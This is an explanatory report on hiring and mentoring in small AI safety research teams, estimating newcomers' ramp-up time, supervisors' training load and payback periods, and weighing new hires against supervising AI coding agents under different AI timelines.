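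#### Who does the starter tasks

Newcomers have traditionally started with small bugs and other routine jobs, which are also the tasks that AI handles best. *Perspective on AI and quantum open-source software* warns that agents could take over this work in open-source projects, which use it to recruit and train future maintainers. By the second quarter of 2026, AI had written about half the code at the companies DX measured, so agents are presumably already doing many small fixes that a team would once have saved for a new hire.

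Direct evidence is scarce. Many open-source projects label easy tasks "good first issue" to attract newcomers. *A Longitudinal Analysis of Good First Issue Practices and Newcomer Pull Requests* (Hoshikawa, Tanaka and colleagues, 2026) tracked these labels in 37 popular projects from July 2021 to June 2025. On average, 0.91 percent of all issues had such a label until January 2024, and 0.63 percent did after that. Newcomers responded to about 27 percent of the labelled tasks throughout, but the share of their attempts that projects accepted fell from 61.9 percent in the year to June 2023 to 42.2 percent in the year to June 2025.

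It is unclear whether AI caused either decline. Only seven of the 30 projects that used the labels showed a clear decrease, and two showed an increase. At least two of the seven had taken steps against spam around the time they stopped labelling tasks, perhaps because low-quality AI contributions had made the labels more trouble than they were worth. Hoshikawa and colleagues call this link anecdotal. Their records also end before the agents of 2026 appeared, and they did not count how many easy tasks agents had completed.

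A team can still set aside some easy tasks for newcomers. *Perspective on AI and quantum open-source software* recommends that newcomers work out their own approach before asking AI for code, and that projects later give them a similar task without AI to see what they have learned. Newcomers produce little in their first weeks anyway, so a team loses almost nothing by letting one spend a day on a small bug that an agent might fix in minutes, as long as the fix isn't urgent and no colleague has to spend the day helping.

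## What is known about ramp-up and mentoring time in AI safety research

No known study has measured how long new members of AI safety teams take to become fully productive, or how much of their colleagues' time they use before then. The nearest evidence comes from training programmes, where participants typically get one to three hours of a mentor's time a week. Most of those who stay on for several extra months publish something. Safety organizations also report having too few senior people to supervise juniors. Nearly all of this evidence is self-reported, and programme participants differ from permanent staff in ways that make them look quicker to train and seem to need less of their colleagues' time.

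### How much time mentors give

MATS, originally short for ML Alignment & Theory Scholars, pairs people entering AI safety research with experienced researchers. During its ten-week programme in the winter of 2023–24, fellows reported that their mentors spent a median of two hours a week communicating with them, and a mean of three. In a 40-hour week, that is a training load of 0.05 at the median and 0.075 at the mean. American employers reported a load of 0.18 for ordinary new hires over their first three months.

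The fellows' figures are probably too low, because fellows don't see mentors reading drafts or working out in advance whether a project is feasible. MATS also employed research managers, who met fellows regularly, tracked their progress and helped settle disagreements.

A small team has no research managers, but its mentors would not necessarily take on all of their work. The median mentor thought the research managers had given them only four extra productive hours over the ten weeks, and 57 percent of mentors said they would probably not have given the same help themselves. Without research managers, fellows might have received less help and progressed more slowly.

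Mentoring takes time from research. Of the mentors MATS surveyed, 95 percent said one more fellow would have reduced progress on their own projects, and 20 percent said it would also have reduced the time they had for their other fellows. But mentors often named progress on their own projects as a benefit of mentoring, which offset some of the lost time.

More recent arrangements are similar. According to MATS's *Autumn 2026*, fellows should expect at least an hour a week with their mentor. At the Alignment Research Center, a small non-profit that takes MATS fellows, two or three hours is not unusual. Its fellows also spend about a quarter of their time, or roughly ten hours a week, collaborating with other researchers or learning about their work. If each of those hours took an hour from one colleague, who gained nothing from it, the total load including mentoring would be about 0.3 of a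 full-time colleague. The real figure must be lower, because collaboration usually helps both people.

In the cohort described in *MATS mentor selection*, the median fellow shared a mentor with two others. At three hours a week each, three fellows take up nine hours, more than a fifth of the mentor's working week, unless the mentor meets them together.

Neel Nanda, who leads a team at Google DeepMind that studies how AI models work internally, has fellows work in pairs. In his 2025 call for applicants, *Neel Nanda MATS Applications Open (Due Aug 29)*, he offered each pair a weekly 90-minute meeting and some help over Slack. The meetings alone would take about 45 minutes of his time per fellow each week, or about 2% of a 40-hour week.

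### What fellows produce

Ten weeks is seldom long enough to finish a research project. MATS surveyed fellows who stayed for a four-month extension after the winter programme. They generally felt that they had only begun to build momentum in the first ten weeks and were far from having publishable results. About 75 percent of them eventually published a paper, a blog post or code.

Fewer fellows published a peer-reviewed paper. MATS gives the figure once as 57 percent of the whole group and once as 57 percent of those who had published anything, which would be about 43 percent of the group. Only 16 and 18 of the 36 fellows answered the surveys, and successful fellows may have been more willing to answer. Fellows also needed a mentor's endorsement and independent funding to enter the extension, so the results leave out many of those who had made the least progress.

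Nanda's fellows have done better. Nanda says all the recent ones published a paper as joint first author at a leading machine-learning conference, although they often needed an extension of three to 12 months to finish it. Five of the eight fellows in one 2025 cohort had little previous experience in his field.

Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, runs a similar scheme called the Anthropic Fellows Program. It planned a pilot in 2025 for 10 to 15 people, who would work for six months and each produce a paper. The programme now lasts four months. More than 200 fellows have taken part, and Anthropic reports that over 65 percent have published work from their fellowship. In an earlier advertisement, Anthropic said that over 80 percent of fellows had produced papers. The two figures don't show whether later fellows did worse, because someone can produce a paper without publishing it and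 recent fellows may still be finishing theirs.

| Programme | Length | Mentor's time | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATS, winter 2023–24 | 10 weeks, plus 4 months for some | 2 hours a week per fellow (median), 3 hours (mean) | About 75% of extension fellows published in some form |
| Nanda's MATS group, early 2026 | 12 weeks, after a 5-week trial | 1.5 hours a week per pair | All recent fellows published at a leading conference |
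| MATS, autumn 2026 | 10 weeks, plus 6–12 months for some | At least 1 hour a week | No figures yet (scheduled to end on 4 December 2026) |
| Anthropic Fellows | 6 months in the pilot, now 4 | Weekly research meetings | Over 65% of all fellows published |

### Why fellows are a poor guide to permanent hires

Fellows are unusually highly selected. About 2,200 people applied to MATS for summer 2026 and about 120 received offers, according to *MATS fellow selection* (2026), an unsigned analysis of the programme's records. Nanda's applicants spend about 12 hours on a research problem. Around 32 then go through a five-week trial, and about eight continue.

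MATS relies more on selecting people who already have most of the skills than on its own teaching. In *Talent Needs of Technical AI Safety Teams* (2024), yams, Jones and colleagues explain that these skills usually take years to develop, so a ten-week programme does better to pick people who are already "90 percent of the way there". Fellows' time in the programme is therefore only the last part of their training.

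An employer can be just as selective, but screening does not reliably identify the people who will do well. *MATS fellow selection* reports that application information explained 8, 34 and 26 percent of the variation in mentors' later ratings in three cohorts. Scores on a timed programming test predicted who was admitted but not how mentors later rated them. The second result is partly because most low scorers were not admitted, so mentors never rated them.

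Fellows also start with an easier problem than many permanent researchers. At Anthropic, mentors pitch project ideas, and fellows choose among them and shape them with the mentor's help, so an experienced person has already judged that the question is worth asking and that someone might answer it in four months. Fellows there work mainly with outside tools, such as openly available models, so they don't have to learn the company's internal systems. Permanent engineers do, and yams and colleagues write that many developers would struggle in the huge codebases of the leading AI companies.

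A fellow who publishes a paper may still be unable to work independently. MATS interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders in late 2025, and some said that three-month projects are often too short to show whether someone can do research independently or does well only under close supervision. A first paper is therefore more like a developer's tenth pull request, an early milestone, than a sign of full productivity.

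Ramp-up can look shorter than it is when fellows become permanent staff. Over 35 percent of past fellows have joined Anthropic full time, after working with the company's researchers for four months or more. Estimates that count from their first day of employment leave out both those months and the time mentors spent with them.

### How research differs from software work

Researchers could track how new developers' monthly output rose and leveled off because developers submit code every week or so. A safety researcher may produce no finished work for half a year and then complete a paper. If an established researcher averages two papers a year, a newcomer averages one, and both finish them at random times, the established researcher has a 14 percent chance of finishing none in a given year and the newcomer has a 37 percent chance. A year of publication records would therefore often fail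 to show which of them was fully productive.

The slowest skill to learn is research taste, the judgement of which problems to pursue, which experiment would settle a question and when to give up. Nanda argues that it takes a long time to acquire because the feedback is poor, but very little time to use. A programmer can test a change within minutes, while a researcher may wait six months to find out whether a project was a good choice. Even then, the project may have failed for some other reason.

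At that rate, a junior researcher working on one project at a time sees the results of six choices in three years. In the same period, Nanda supervised more than 30 papers by MATS fellows. He describes his main role as lending fellows his judgement while they develop their own, and an hour or two a week can be enough for that.

A junior researcher can therefore depend heavily on a mentor who spends little time with them. Someone who needs only an hour a week may go badly wrong without it, for example by spending three months on an experiment that could never have answered the question. The mentor's hour is also hard to replace, because few colleagues can tell which project is a dead end.

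Experience in another field may help less than an employer expects. Nanda writes in *My Research Process* that research taste often transfers poorly between fields. He recommends that newcomers predict their mentor's answer before hearing it and review each decision once they know the result, so that they learn more from the few decisions they make. But he expects taste to take a while to develop, especially for large decisions such as choosing a project.

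### What safety organizations report about their limits

The organizations MATS interviewed in 2025 described a shortage of supervisors more than a shortage of applicants. Even organizations with enough money to hire were limited by how many juniors each senior researcher could supervise well. Many organizations therefore looked for people who could work independently and contribute almost at once. They relied heavily on having worked with a candidate before, or on a reference from someone they trusted who had.

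MATS did not publish a maximum number of juniors per supervisor, and it describes the findings as a synthesis of impressions. It also has an interest in the conclusion, since it trains the people whom these organizations say they lack time to train. But nearly all of its own mentors said that another fellow would reduce their research time, which fits this account. At some larger organizations, the limit was instead approval for more posts, since they had people free to supervise.

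In 31 interviews in early 2024, yams and colleagues heard that a good experimental researcher from outside the field could need six months or more to build up specialist knowledge. They also found that most small safety organizations had grown around one person's research idea. In such a team, the founder may be the only one who can judge whether a newcomer's project fits, even if many colleagues can help with code. As organizations approached 20 staff, they began to need people whose main job was managing others.

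Nanda told 80,000 Hours, a careers-advice organization, that he enjoys managing people but thinks many researchers do it only grudgingly.

More people seem willing to mentor than before. *AI safety undervalues founders*, a blog post by a founder in the field, reports that applications to be a MATS mentor have been growing 2.2-fold a year and applications to be a fellow 1.8-fold. The number of researchers working in the field has grown only 1.25-fold a year. The author admits to having less support for the post's opinions than they would like. Mentoring someone for ten weeks is also a much smaller commitment than supervising a permanent colleague.

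#### Teams that are growing

A new alignment team at Arcadia Impact in London started with almost no existing staff. In *Learnings from starting an AI safety research team* (Draganov and Robertson, 2026), the team's research lead and one of Arcadia's directors describe hiring seven researchers to begin at the same time, which they call highly unusual. The team works closely with the UK government's AI Security Institute, so new hires may get some help from researchers there.

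If each of the seven needed two hours a week from the research lead, the amount the median MATS fellow received, that would take 14 hours, or about a third of his working week. He was also acting as programme manager, a role the team was advertising to fill. Draganov and Robertson wrote four months after they began building the team, too early to know how long its members would take to become fully productive.

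They put a lot of effort into choosing people. They paid 50 applicants about $200 each to write a research proposal in four hours, and marked the proposals without knowing who had written them. Draganov thought they could have judged research ability about as well from these proposals and the applicants' references alone as they did with the full process. Interviews were more useful for judging whether someone would fit in.

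Established groups are growing too. Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deceptive behaviour, had about 35 staff and wanted to grow by at least half, according to its 2026 job advertisement *People Ops, Associate/Senior Associate (Expression of Interest)*. Its *Apollo Update May 2026* announced further hiring rounds for the second half of the year. METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems, wrote in its *February 2026 progress report* that it was "investing heavily in hiring".

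These plans are weak evidence that the organizations can absorb so many newcomers, because managers find that out only after the newcomers start. Apollo Research does not currently take interns (*We’re hiring*), and a shortage of supervisors is one possible reason. Its candidates typically have four hours of interviews in the last two stages alone, so staff spend considerable time on each hire before that person starts.

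#### What AI changes

AI tools may widen the gap between junior and senior staff. Organizations told MATS that experienced engineers notice and fix poor design in AI-written code, while junior engineers often accept it and someone then has to rewrite the code. The organizations expected to need fewer juniors for routine technical work within two to five years, and more people with good judgement.

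If they are right, established researchers will increasingly direct AI systems and decide what those systems should work on. A newcomer could then run a first experiment within days and still take as long as before to become fully productive, because the remaining skill takes the longest to learn.

### Estimates for three roles

The table gives values of ramp-up time (T), initial relative output (p0) and initial training load (m0) that a safety team can use in its own calculation. Nobody has measured any of them in a safety team. "Measured" values come from software projects' records, "reported" values are based on estimates by employers or MATS fellows, and "assumed" values are judgements.

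| Role | Quantity | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Research engineer | T | 6 months (measured) | 9 months (assumed) | 18 months (assumed) |
| Research engineer | p0 | 0 (assumed) | 0.25 (assumed) | 0.5 (reported) |
| Research engineer | m0 | 0.3 (reported) | 0.5 (reported) | 0.75 (assumed) |
| Experienced researcher | T | 3 months (assumed) | 8 months (reported) | 13 months (reported) |
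| Experienced researcher | p0 | 0.25 (assumed) | 0.5 (reported) | 0.6 (reported) |
| Experienced researcher | m0 | 0.05 (reported) | 0.3 (reported) | 0.5 (reported) |
| Junior researcher | T | 12 months (assumed) | 24 months (assumed) | 36 months (measured) |
| Junior researcher | p0 | 0 (assumed) | 0.1 (assumed) | 0.25 (assumed) |
| Junior researcher | m0 | 0.08 (reported) | 0.5 (reported) | 0.75 (assumed) |

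Low and high refer to the size of the number. A low T or m0 is good for the team, but a low p0 is bad.

The six months for research engineers is roughly how long developers' monthly task counts took to level off in smaller software projects. The high value is 18 months, which combines the 12 months that developers needed in a large project with the six months of specialist learning that yams and colleagues heard about. Some engineers will do both kinds of learning at once and take less time.

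For experienced researchers, the figures of eight and 13 months are Danish managers' estimates for people with at least ten years of relevant experience. Eight months is the estimate for all jobs, and 13 months is for the jobs that take longest to learn. Three months would suit someone who already knows the team and brings a project along. The p0 of 0.6 and m0 of 0.3 are American employers' averages, adjusted for Bishop's finding that relevant experience raises early productivity by a quarter and cuts training costs by a third.

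The values for junior researchers are the least certain. Twelve months is about the length of a MATS programme with its extension, and 36 months is the shortest time in which software developers mastered the hardest tasks. American employers rated the average newcomer's initial output at about half of the maximum, but those jobs were mostly much simpler, so the value in the table is far lower. The high training load of 0.75 allows for newcomers who need as much help as German firms reported.

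The training load probably falls to an hour or two a week within a few months, as the newcomer stops asking about tools and procedures, and then stays there until they can choose projects without help. If it instead fell in a straight line over the whole ramp-up, the middle values for a junior researcher would imply an average of ten hours of help a week for two years, more than three times what the average MATS fellow received from a mentor.

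## How fast a small safety team can grow

A safety team of six with two people who can supervise research can train about two newcomers at a time. Hiring two research engineers lowers output by about 8 percent at first, and the team makes up the loss in under four months. Hiring two junior researchers lowers output by about 13 percent, and the team may need more than a year to make up the loss. Experienced researchers may raise output from the first day. These figures are rough because nobody has measured how long new hires on a safety team take to become productive. Supervisors usually run out of time before the fall in output becomes too large to accept.

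### Three kinds of hire

On the middle estimates, a new research engineer at first produces a quarter of full output and takes up half of a colleague's time, and reaches full productivity in nine months. Each hire therefore lowers the team's output on the first day by 0.5 − 0.25 = 0.25 of a person's work, or about 4 percent for a team of six. Output returns to its earlier level after 0.25 × 9/1.25 = 1.8 months, and the team has made up the lost work after 3.6 months.

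The cautious rows below combine the longest ramp-up, the lowest starting output and the heaviest training load for each role. A single hire is unlikely to have all three.

| One hire on a team of six | Immediate change in output | Break-even point (months) | Payback time (months) | Most hires at once for a fall of up to 10% | Most hires at once for a fall of up to 25% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Research engineer, middle values | −4% | 1.8 | 3.6 | 2 | 6 |
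| Research engineer, cautious | −13% | 7.7 | 15.4 | 0 | 2 |
| Experienced researcher, middle values | +3% | At once | At once | No limit | No limit |
| Experienced researcher, cautious | −4% | 2.6 | 5.2 | 2 | 6 |
| Junior researcher, middle values | −7% | 6.9 | 13.7 | 1 | 3 |
| Junior researcher, cautious | −13% | 15.4 | 30.9 | 0 | 2 |

Supervisors' time limits how many experienced researchers a team of six can hire. The formula sets no such limit, because an experienced researcher starts at half of full output and needs only 0.3 of a colleague's time.

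The estimate of 13.7 months for the junior researcher's payback time is probably too high, because it assumes that the training load falls in a straight line over two years, which is unlikely. If the load instead falls from half of a colleague's time to two hours a week over six months, and stays there until the end of the ramp-up, the payback time is 7.3 months.

### Supervisors run out of time first

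The number of newcomers a team can train at once is roughly

supervisors × share of time each can give ÷ training load per newcomer.

Two supervisors who each spend half their time training newcomers can train 2 × 0.5/0.25 = 4 at once if each newcomer takes up a quarter of a person's time. But engineers and junior researchers each take up about half of a person's time at first, so the same supervisors can start with only two of them, or with three experienced researchers.

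By comparison, the team could hire six engineers if it accepted a 25 percent fall in output. But they would need full-time help from three people in the first week, and the team has only two supervisors.

The limit is higher for engineers than for junior researchers. Any colleague can explain the tools and the code, so the other four members might give half of the help an engineer needs. The supervisors could then support four engineers instead of two. A junior researcher also has to learn which experiments are worth running, and only the supervisors can teach that.

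Half of a supervisor's time is a lot to spend on training, since supervisors also have their own research and four colleagues who need their advice. If each supervisor can spare only a quarter of their time, the team can train one engineer or junior researcher at a time. The limit is also one if one of the two supervisors leaves and the other still spends half their time on training. If the team already has two newcomers at that point, training both would take all of the remaining supervisor's time.

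### Hiring together or one at a time

A team that wants four research engineers within a year could hire all four now, hire one every three months, or start with two and add another whenever its supervisors have enough time.

| Plan for four engineers | Lowest team output | Peak training time, in full-time supervisors | Net gain after a year (person-months) |
|---|---|---|---|
| All four at once | 5.0 | 2.0 | 25.5 |
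| Two at once, a third after 4.5 months, a fourth after 7.5 | 5.5 | 1.0 | 15.1 |
| One every three months | 5.75 | 1.0 | 10.6 |

Hiring everyone at once gains the most person-months in theory, but both supervisors would have to stop all their other work at the start. If each supervisor can spend at most half the week on training, the best plan is to hire two people immediately and add others as the earlier hires need less help. In the first year, this gains over four person-months more than hiring at even intervals, with the same peak demand on the supervisors.

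A team could also hire four people and give each half the usual help. Schaffel and colleagues assumed in their military simulation that halving the help doubles the ramp-up time. Under that rule, the hires would take 18 months to ramp up instead of nine, and the team would gain 16 person-months in the first year. That is slightly more than the staged plan gains, although the staged team is producing more each month by the end of the year. In research, thin supervision may slow new hires more than the rule assumes, because one missed conversation can delay their work by months.

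Hiring in pairs has a further advantage if supervisors can teach two people together, as Nanda does with his fellows. If half of the help each engineer needs is the same for both, a pair takes up 0.75 of a person's time at first instead of 1.

Leaving a gap between hires lets the team see how much help the first one needs before it makes a second offer, which is useful because newcomers vary so much. If the team finds after a month that the first hire takes up three quarters of a supervisor's time, it can delay the second.

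### Which assumption matters most

The table shows how payback changes when one value at a time moves across its plausible range and the others stay at their middle values.

| Value changed | Research engineer, payback in months | Junior researcher, payback in months |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3.6 | 13.7 |
| Ramp-up time, shortest to longest | 2.4 to 7.2 | 6.9 to 20.6 |
| Starting output, highest to lowest | 0 to 6.0 | 9.6 to 16.0 |
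| Starting training load, lightest to heaviest | 0.9 to 6.0 | 0 to 18.9 |

Starting output matters slightly more than the other two factors for engineers, while the training load matters most for junior researchers. The training load also determines how many juniors the two supervisors can supervise, which in principle ranges from 12 at the lightest load (0.08) to one at the heaviest (0.75).

The training load is also the easiest of the three to measure. A researcher's output takes years to measure, but two supervisors can write down the hours they spend on a newcomer in the first month. The team would learn more about its own limit from that record than from any survey of American employers.

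### The case for growing faster

A temporary fall in output matters little if the team will need more people for years. With the middle values, the accumulated loss from hiring a junior researcher peaks at about 1.4 person-months, and by the end of the second year the team has gained 7.2 person-months.

Marius Hobbhahn argued for more investment in training new people in *There should be more AI safety orgs*, written soon after he started Apollo Research. He wrote that most industries expect new people to contribute little for the first couple of months and treat their training as an upfront cost. Safety organizations could choose people who contributed immediately, which he considered a bad sign for the field because so many others could not find a place in it.

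Hobbhahn guessed that there were about twice as many people who could contribute meaningfully within a month as there were jobs. If organizations were willing to mentor people for up to half a year, he guessed there would be 20 times as many people as jobs. He had no solid method for either figure, but a tenfold difference would mean that the number of people a team can choose from depends largely on how long it is willing to mentor them.

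The supply of partly trained people has probably grown since then. *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* projects that 2,000 to 2,500 people will finish research fellowships in 2026. If each team of six hired two of them, employing them all would require at least 1,000 teams.

Training can also benefit the field when it doesn't benefit the team. A junior researcher who quits after a year leaves the team 0.6 person-months worse off on balance but, to the extent that the skills carry over, starts at the next safety team producing more than half as much as an established researcher. Hobbhahn made a similar point about Redwood Research, a safety organization that tried to grow fairly quickly and later shrank. He thought that even on the least favourable reading, it had produced many talented researchers.

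He answered the objection that mentors are scarce by saying that people learn to mentor by doing it, and that many fairly junior researchers would already be good at it. The managers Zhou and Mockus studied would have disagreed, since they waited about five years before trusting developers to mentor. But the potential gain is large. If a third team member learns to supervise and spends half the week doing it, the team can train three newcomers at once instead of two.

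Hobbhahn's argument is weaker as advice on how fast any one team should grow. He wanted the field to grow tenfold every two years, which he thought would probably require new organizations. A team growing at that rate would more than triple each year. If each new hire at first took up half of a colleague's time, ramp-up lasted a year and nobody left, training would take up about 64 percent of incumbents' time. If the team instead took four years to grow tenfold, training would take up about 21 percent.

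### The case for growing slower

A supervisor's hour may be worth much more than an average hour. If it is worth two hours of a typical existing team member's time, and supervisors give all the help, a new engineer takes 7.7 months instead of 3.6 to make up for the output lost to training. A junior researcher takes 22.7 months instead of 13.7. An experienced researcher no longer raises the team's output immediately, but still makes up for the loss within a month and a half.

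A weak hire sets a team back mainly by taking a place that a good engineer could have filled. An engineer who never improves and leaves after six months loses the team 1.5 person-months of work. If the team has room for only two newcomers, a good engineer also can't start in that place for six months, and by the end of the year that delay loses the team another 5.4 person-months.

With junior researchers, it may take a year to see that someone isn't improving, because research gives slow feedback. The team would lose 4.8 person-months of output on such a hire. A hire who succeeds gains the team 7.2 person-months over two years, so the team comes out ahead if more than 40 percent of its junior hires succeed. This estimate leaves out salaries, time spent on recruitment and the strain of dismissing a colleague in a team of six.

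The most serious worry about fast growth is that quality falls without anyone noticing. Growing too quickly can overwhelm a team's capacity to supervise, Teichman warns in *Any recommendation to the juniors on where/how to gain career capital*, a summary of MATS's interviews with safety organizations.

Counting papers or completed experiments would miss much of this. If the supervisors have less time for the four established members and each becomes 5 percent less productive, the team loses 0.2 of a person's work. That is almost as much as it loses at first when an engineer joins, and nobody would connect it with the hire. If one colleague spends three months on a project that a less busy supervisor would have stopped, the lost time equals nearly half of what an engineer adds in the first year.

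Teaching can also improve quality, as it did at the online retailer. The danger is having more newcomers than the supervisors can teach properly. That is a reason not to exceed the limit of two, but not a strong reason to stay below it.

### When the decisive work may fall

Everything so far assumes that a month of research is worth the same whenever the team does it. Many people in AI safety expect AI systems to take over most research at some point, and work that comes too late to influence those systems may be worth much less.

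| Net gain from one hire (person-months) | After 6 months | After 1 year | After 2 years | After 5 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Research engineer | 1.0 | 6.4 | 18.4 | 54.4 |
| Experienced researcher | 3.0 | 8.8 | 20.8 | 56.8 |
| Junior researcher, help declines over two years | −1.4 | −0.6 | 7.2 | 43.2 |
| Junior researcher, most help ends after six months | −0.4 | 2.0 | 10.7 | 46.7 |

How quickly a new hire makes up for the time colleagues spend training them matters a great deal over one year but hardly at all over five. The hire in the original worked example, who takes eight months to do so, adds only three person-months in one year, compared with 51 in five years. If the team spends the first three months of that one year recruiting, the hire has nine months left to work and adds only about half a person-month.

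The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, expects that a superhuman AI researcher will probably arrive in 2027 unless companies or governments deliberately and substantially slow AI development (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026, *Q3.5 Timelines Update*). Roughly, this means that a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the world's best human researchers working without AI. The group's models give arrival dates between February 2027 and mid-2028. The forecasters also give a 35 to 65 percent chance that, before 2028, AI will be better than top human experts at virtually all tasks.

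*Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) gives a much longer forecast, from a panel of experts and professional-level forecasters polled in April and May 2026. The median expert gave an 80 percent chance that, before 2100, most of the panel will agree that artificial general intelligence exists. Assuming that happens, the experts' median date was 2050, with a one-in-four chance by 2039. The superforecasters, people with a strong record of prediction, gave 2047.

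Part of the gap comes from the definitions. The panel was asked about AI that outperforms strong professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation at no more than five times the cost of human labour. AI could replace safety researchers well before it meets that standard.

The panel has also been too cautious about recent progress. Its median expert expected AI to manage software tasks of about 3.4 hours with 80 percent reliability by the end of 2026. METR measured a model at 3.1 hours on 8 May, while the survey was still open. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared forecasts with the previous 18 months of progress and found that superforecasters had underestimated it most, while experts had underestimated it by less.

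That is a reason to give the short forecast considerable weight, but the forecast has been unstable. Less than three months before the November update, even the group's most aggressive model put the chance of the speed-up in AI research that the forecasters now think has happened below 4 percent. A junior researcher takes two years to become fully productive, so a team's view of the horizon could change several times in that period.

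A team that is unsure how long human research will matter can still gain from hiring juniors. Suppose it thinks human research is equally likely to stop mattering after one year or after five, and that the new hire would stay throughout. On the middle values, the team loses 0.6 person-months in the first year and has a 50 percent chance of gaining 43.8 later. The hire is worthwhile even if first-year work is ten times as valuable as later work. On the cautious values, the team loses 5.5 person-months in the first year and has the same chance of gaining 34 later, so the hire is worthwhile only if first-year work is less than about three times as valuable as later work.

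If the team is confident that the decisive work will happen within a year, it should fill its positions with experienced researchers or engineers who can start soon. Junior hires would be more attractive if AI development slowed down, which Lifland and colleagues call for, or if AI did the research but people still had to direct and check it.

### Training a person or running agents

A supervisor can also spend an hour giving work to AI agents, systems that carry out a task over many steps without constant instruction. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) reports estimates that OpenAI published in November 2026 for agents used by its own researchers. Working without human help, the agents completed an estimated 46 percent of tasks that would take a person two to four hours in October, up from 23 percent in March. For tasks of four to eight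 hours, the rate rose from 13 to 35 percent. OpenAI cautioned that part of the increase may be due to changes in which tasks researchers delegated, rather than to better agents.

The return on a supervisor's hour depends on how long it takes to describe the task and check the result:

work gained per supervisor hour = success rate × length of task ÷ supervisor's time per task.

If a three-hour task has a 46 percent success rate and takes a supervisor half an hour to describe and check, each supervisor hour yields 0.46 × 3/0.5 = 2.8 hours of work. If describing and checking take an hour and a half, the yield falls to 0.9 hours, and the supervisor would do better to complete the task alone. Failed attempts count as worthless in this calculation, although a supervisor can often rescue one with a short correction.

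For a newcomer, the equivalent figure is total output divided by the time existing staff spend helping. A new engineer produces 8.6 person-months of work in the first year and uses 2.25 person-months of colleagues' time, a return of 3.8.

| Hours of work gained per hour of help | Over 3 months | Over 1 year | Over 2 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research engineer | 0.9 | 3.8 | 9.2 |
| Experienced researcher | 2.4 | 8.3 | 18.3 |
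| Junior researcher | 0.3 | 0.9 | 2.2 |
| AI agent, half an hour of supervision per task | 2.8 | 2.8 | 2.8 |
| AI agent, an hour and a half per task | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 |

For work due within three months, a supervisor's time is best spent on agents that need little checking. Over a year, an engineer or an experienced researcher returns more per hour of supervision than these agents do. A junior researcher returns less than they do even over two years, but more than an agent that needs an hour and a half of supervision per task.

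The agent rows use October's success rates, which are unlikely to hold after doubling in seven months. But even an agent that never failed would return only six hours per supervisor hour on three-hour tasks, so large further gains depend on longer tasks, which have tended to need more attention. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026) found that people had stepped in at least once in over half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks of the previous six months.

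How well agents work unaided also depends on the task. EconoTimes gives estimated success rates of 79 percent for monitoring training runs and 25 percent for writing the code that runs and serves finished models. A team could reasonably leave the monitoring to agents before it hires anyone to do it. Agents seem less suited to choosing research questions. According to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026), people at OpenAI still set the research priorities, and staff interviewed for the November report criticized the agents' research judgement.

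A small non-profit may also not be able to afford as much agent use as OpenAI. In October, the median researcher there used $2,400 worth of agents a day at list prices, which would come to about $600,000 over 250 working days. The non-profit could probably employ several people for that.

In a survey of 101 people at OpenAI, the median respondent said they would give up 40 percent of their team's headcount to keep AI agents for three months. For a team of six, that is more than two people. But the question covered only a short period, when agents have the greatest advantage over new hires, and OpenAI's staff have far more computing power than a small safety team.

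Agents also need time from the same supervisors who train newcomers. If the two supervisors already spend half the week on training, every hour they spend checking agents' work comes out of their own research. A newcomer who becomes fully productive can take over some of that checking and eventually supervise others, which agents with poor research judgement can't yet do. OpenAI has kept adding people while its use of agents has risen sharply. The effort its researchers put into safety and alignment grew by 77 percent between January and September 2026, which the company attributed partly to new hires and to staff moving over from other work.
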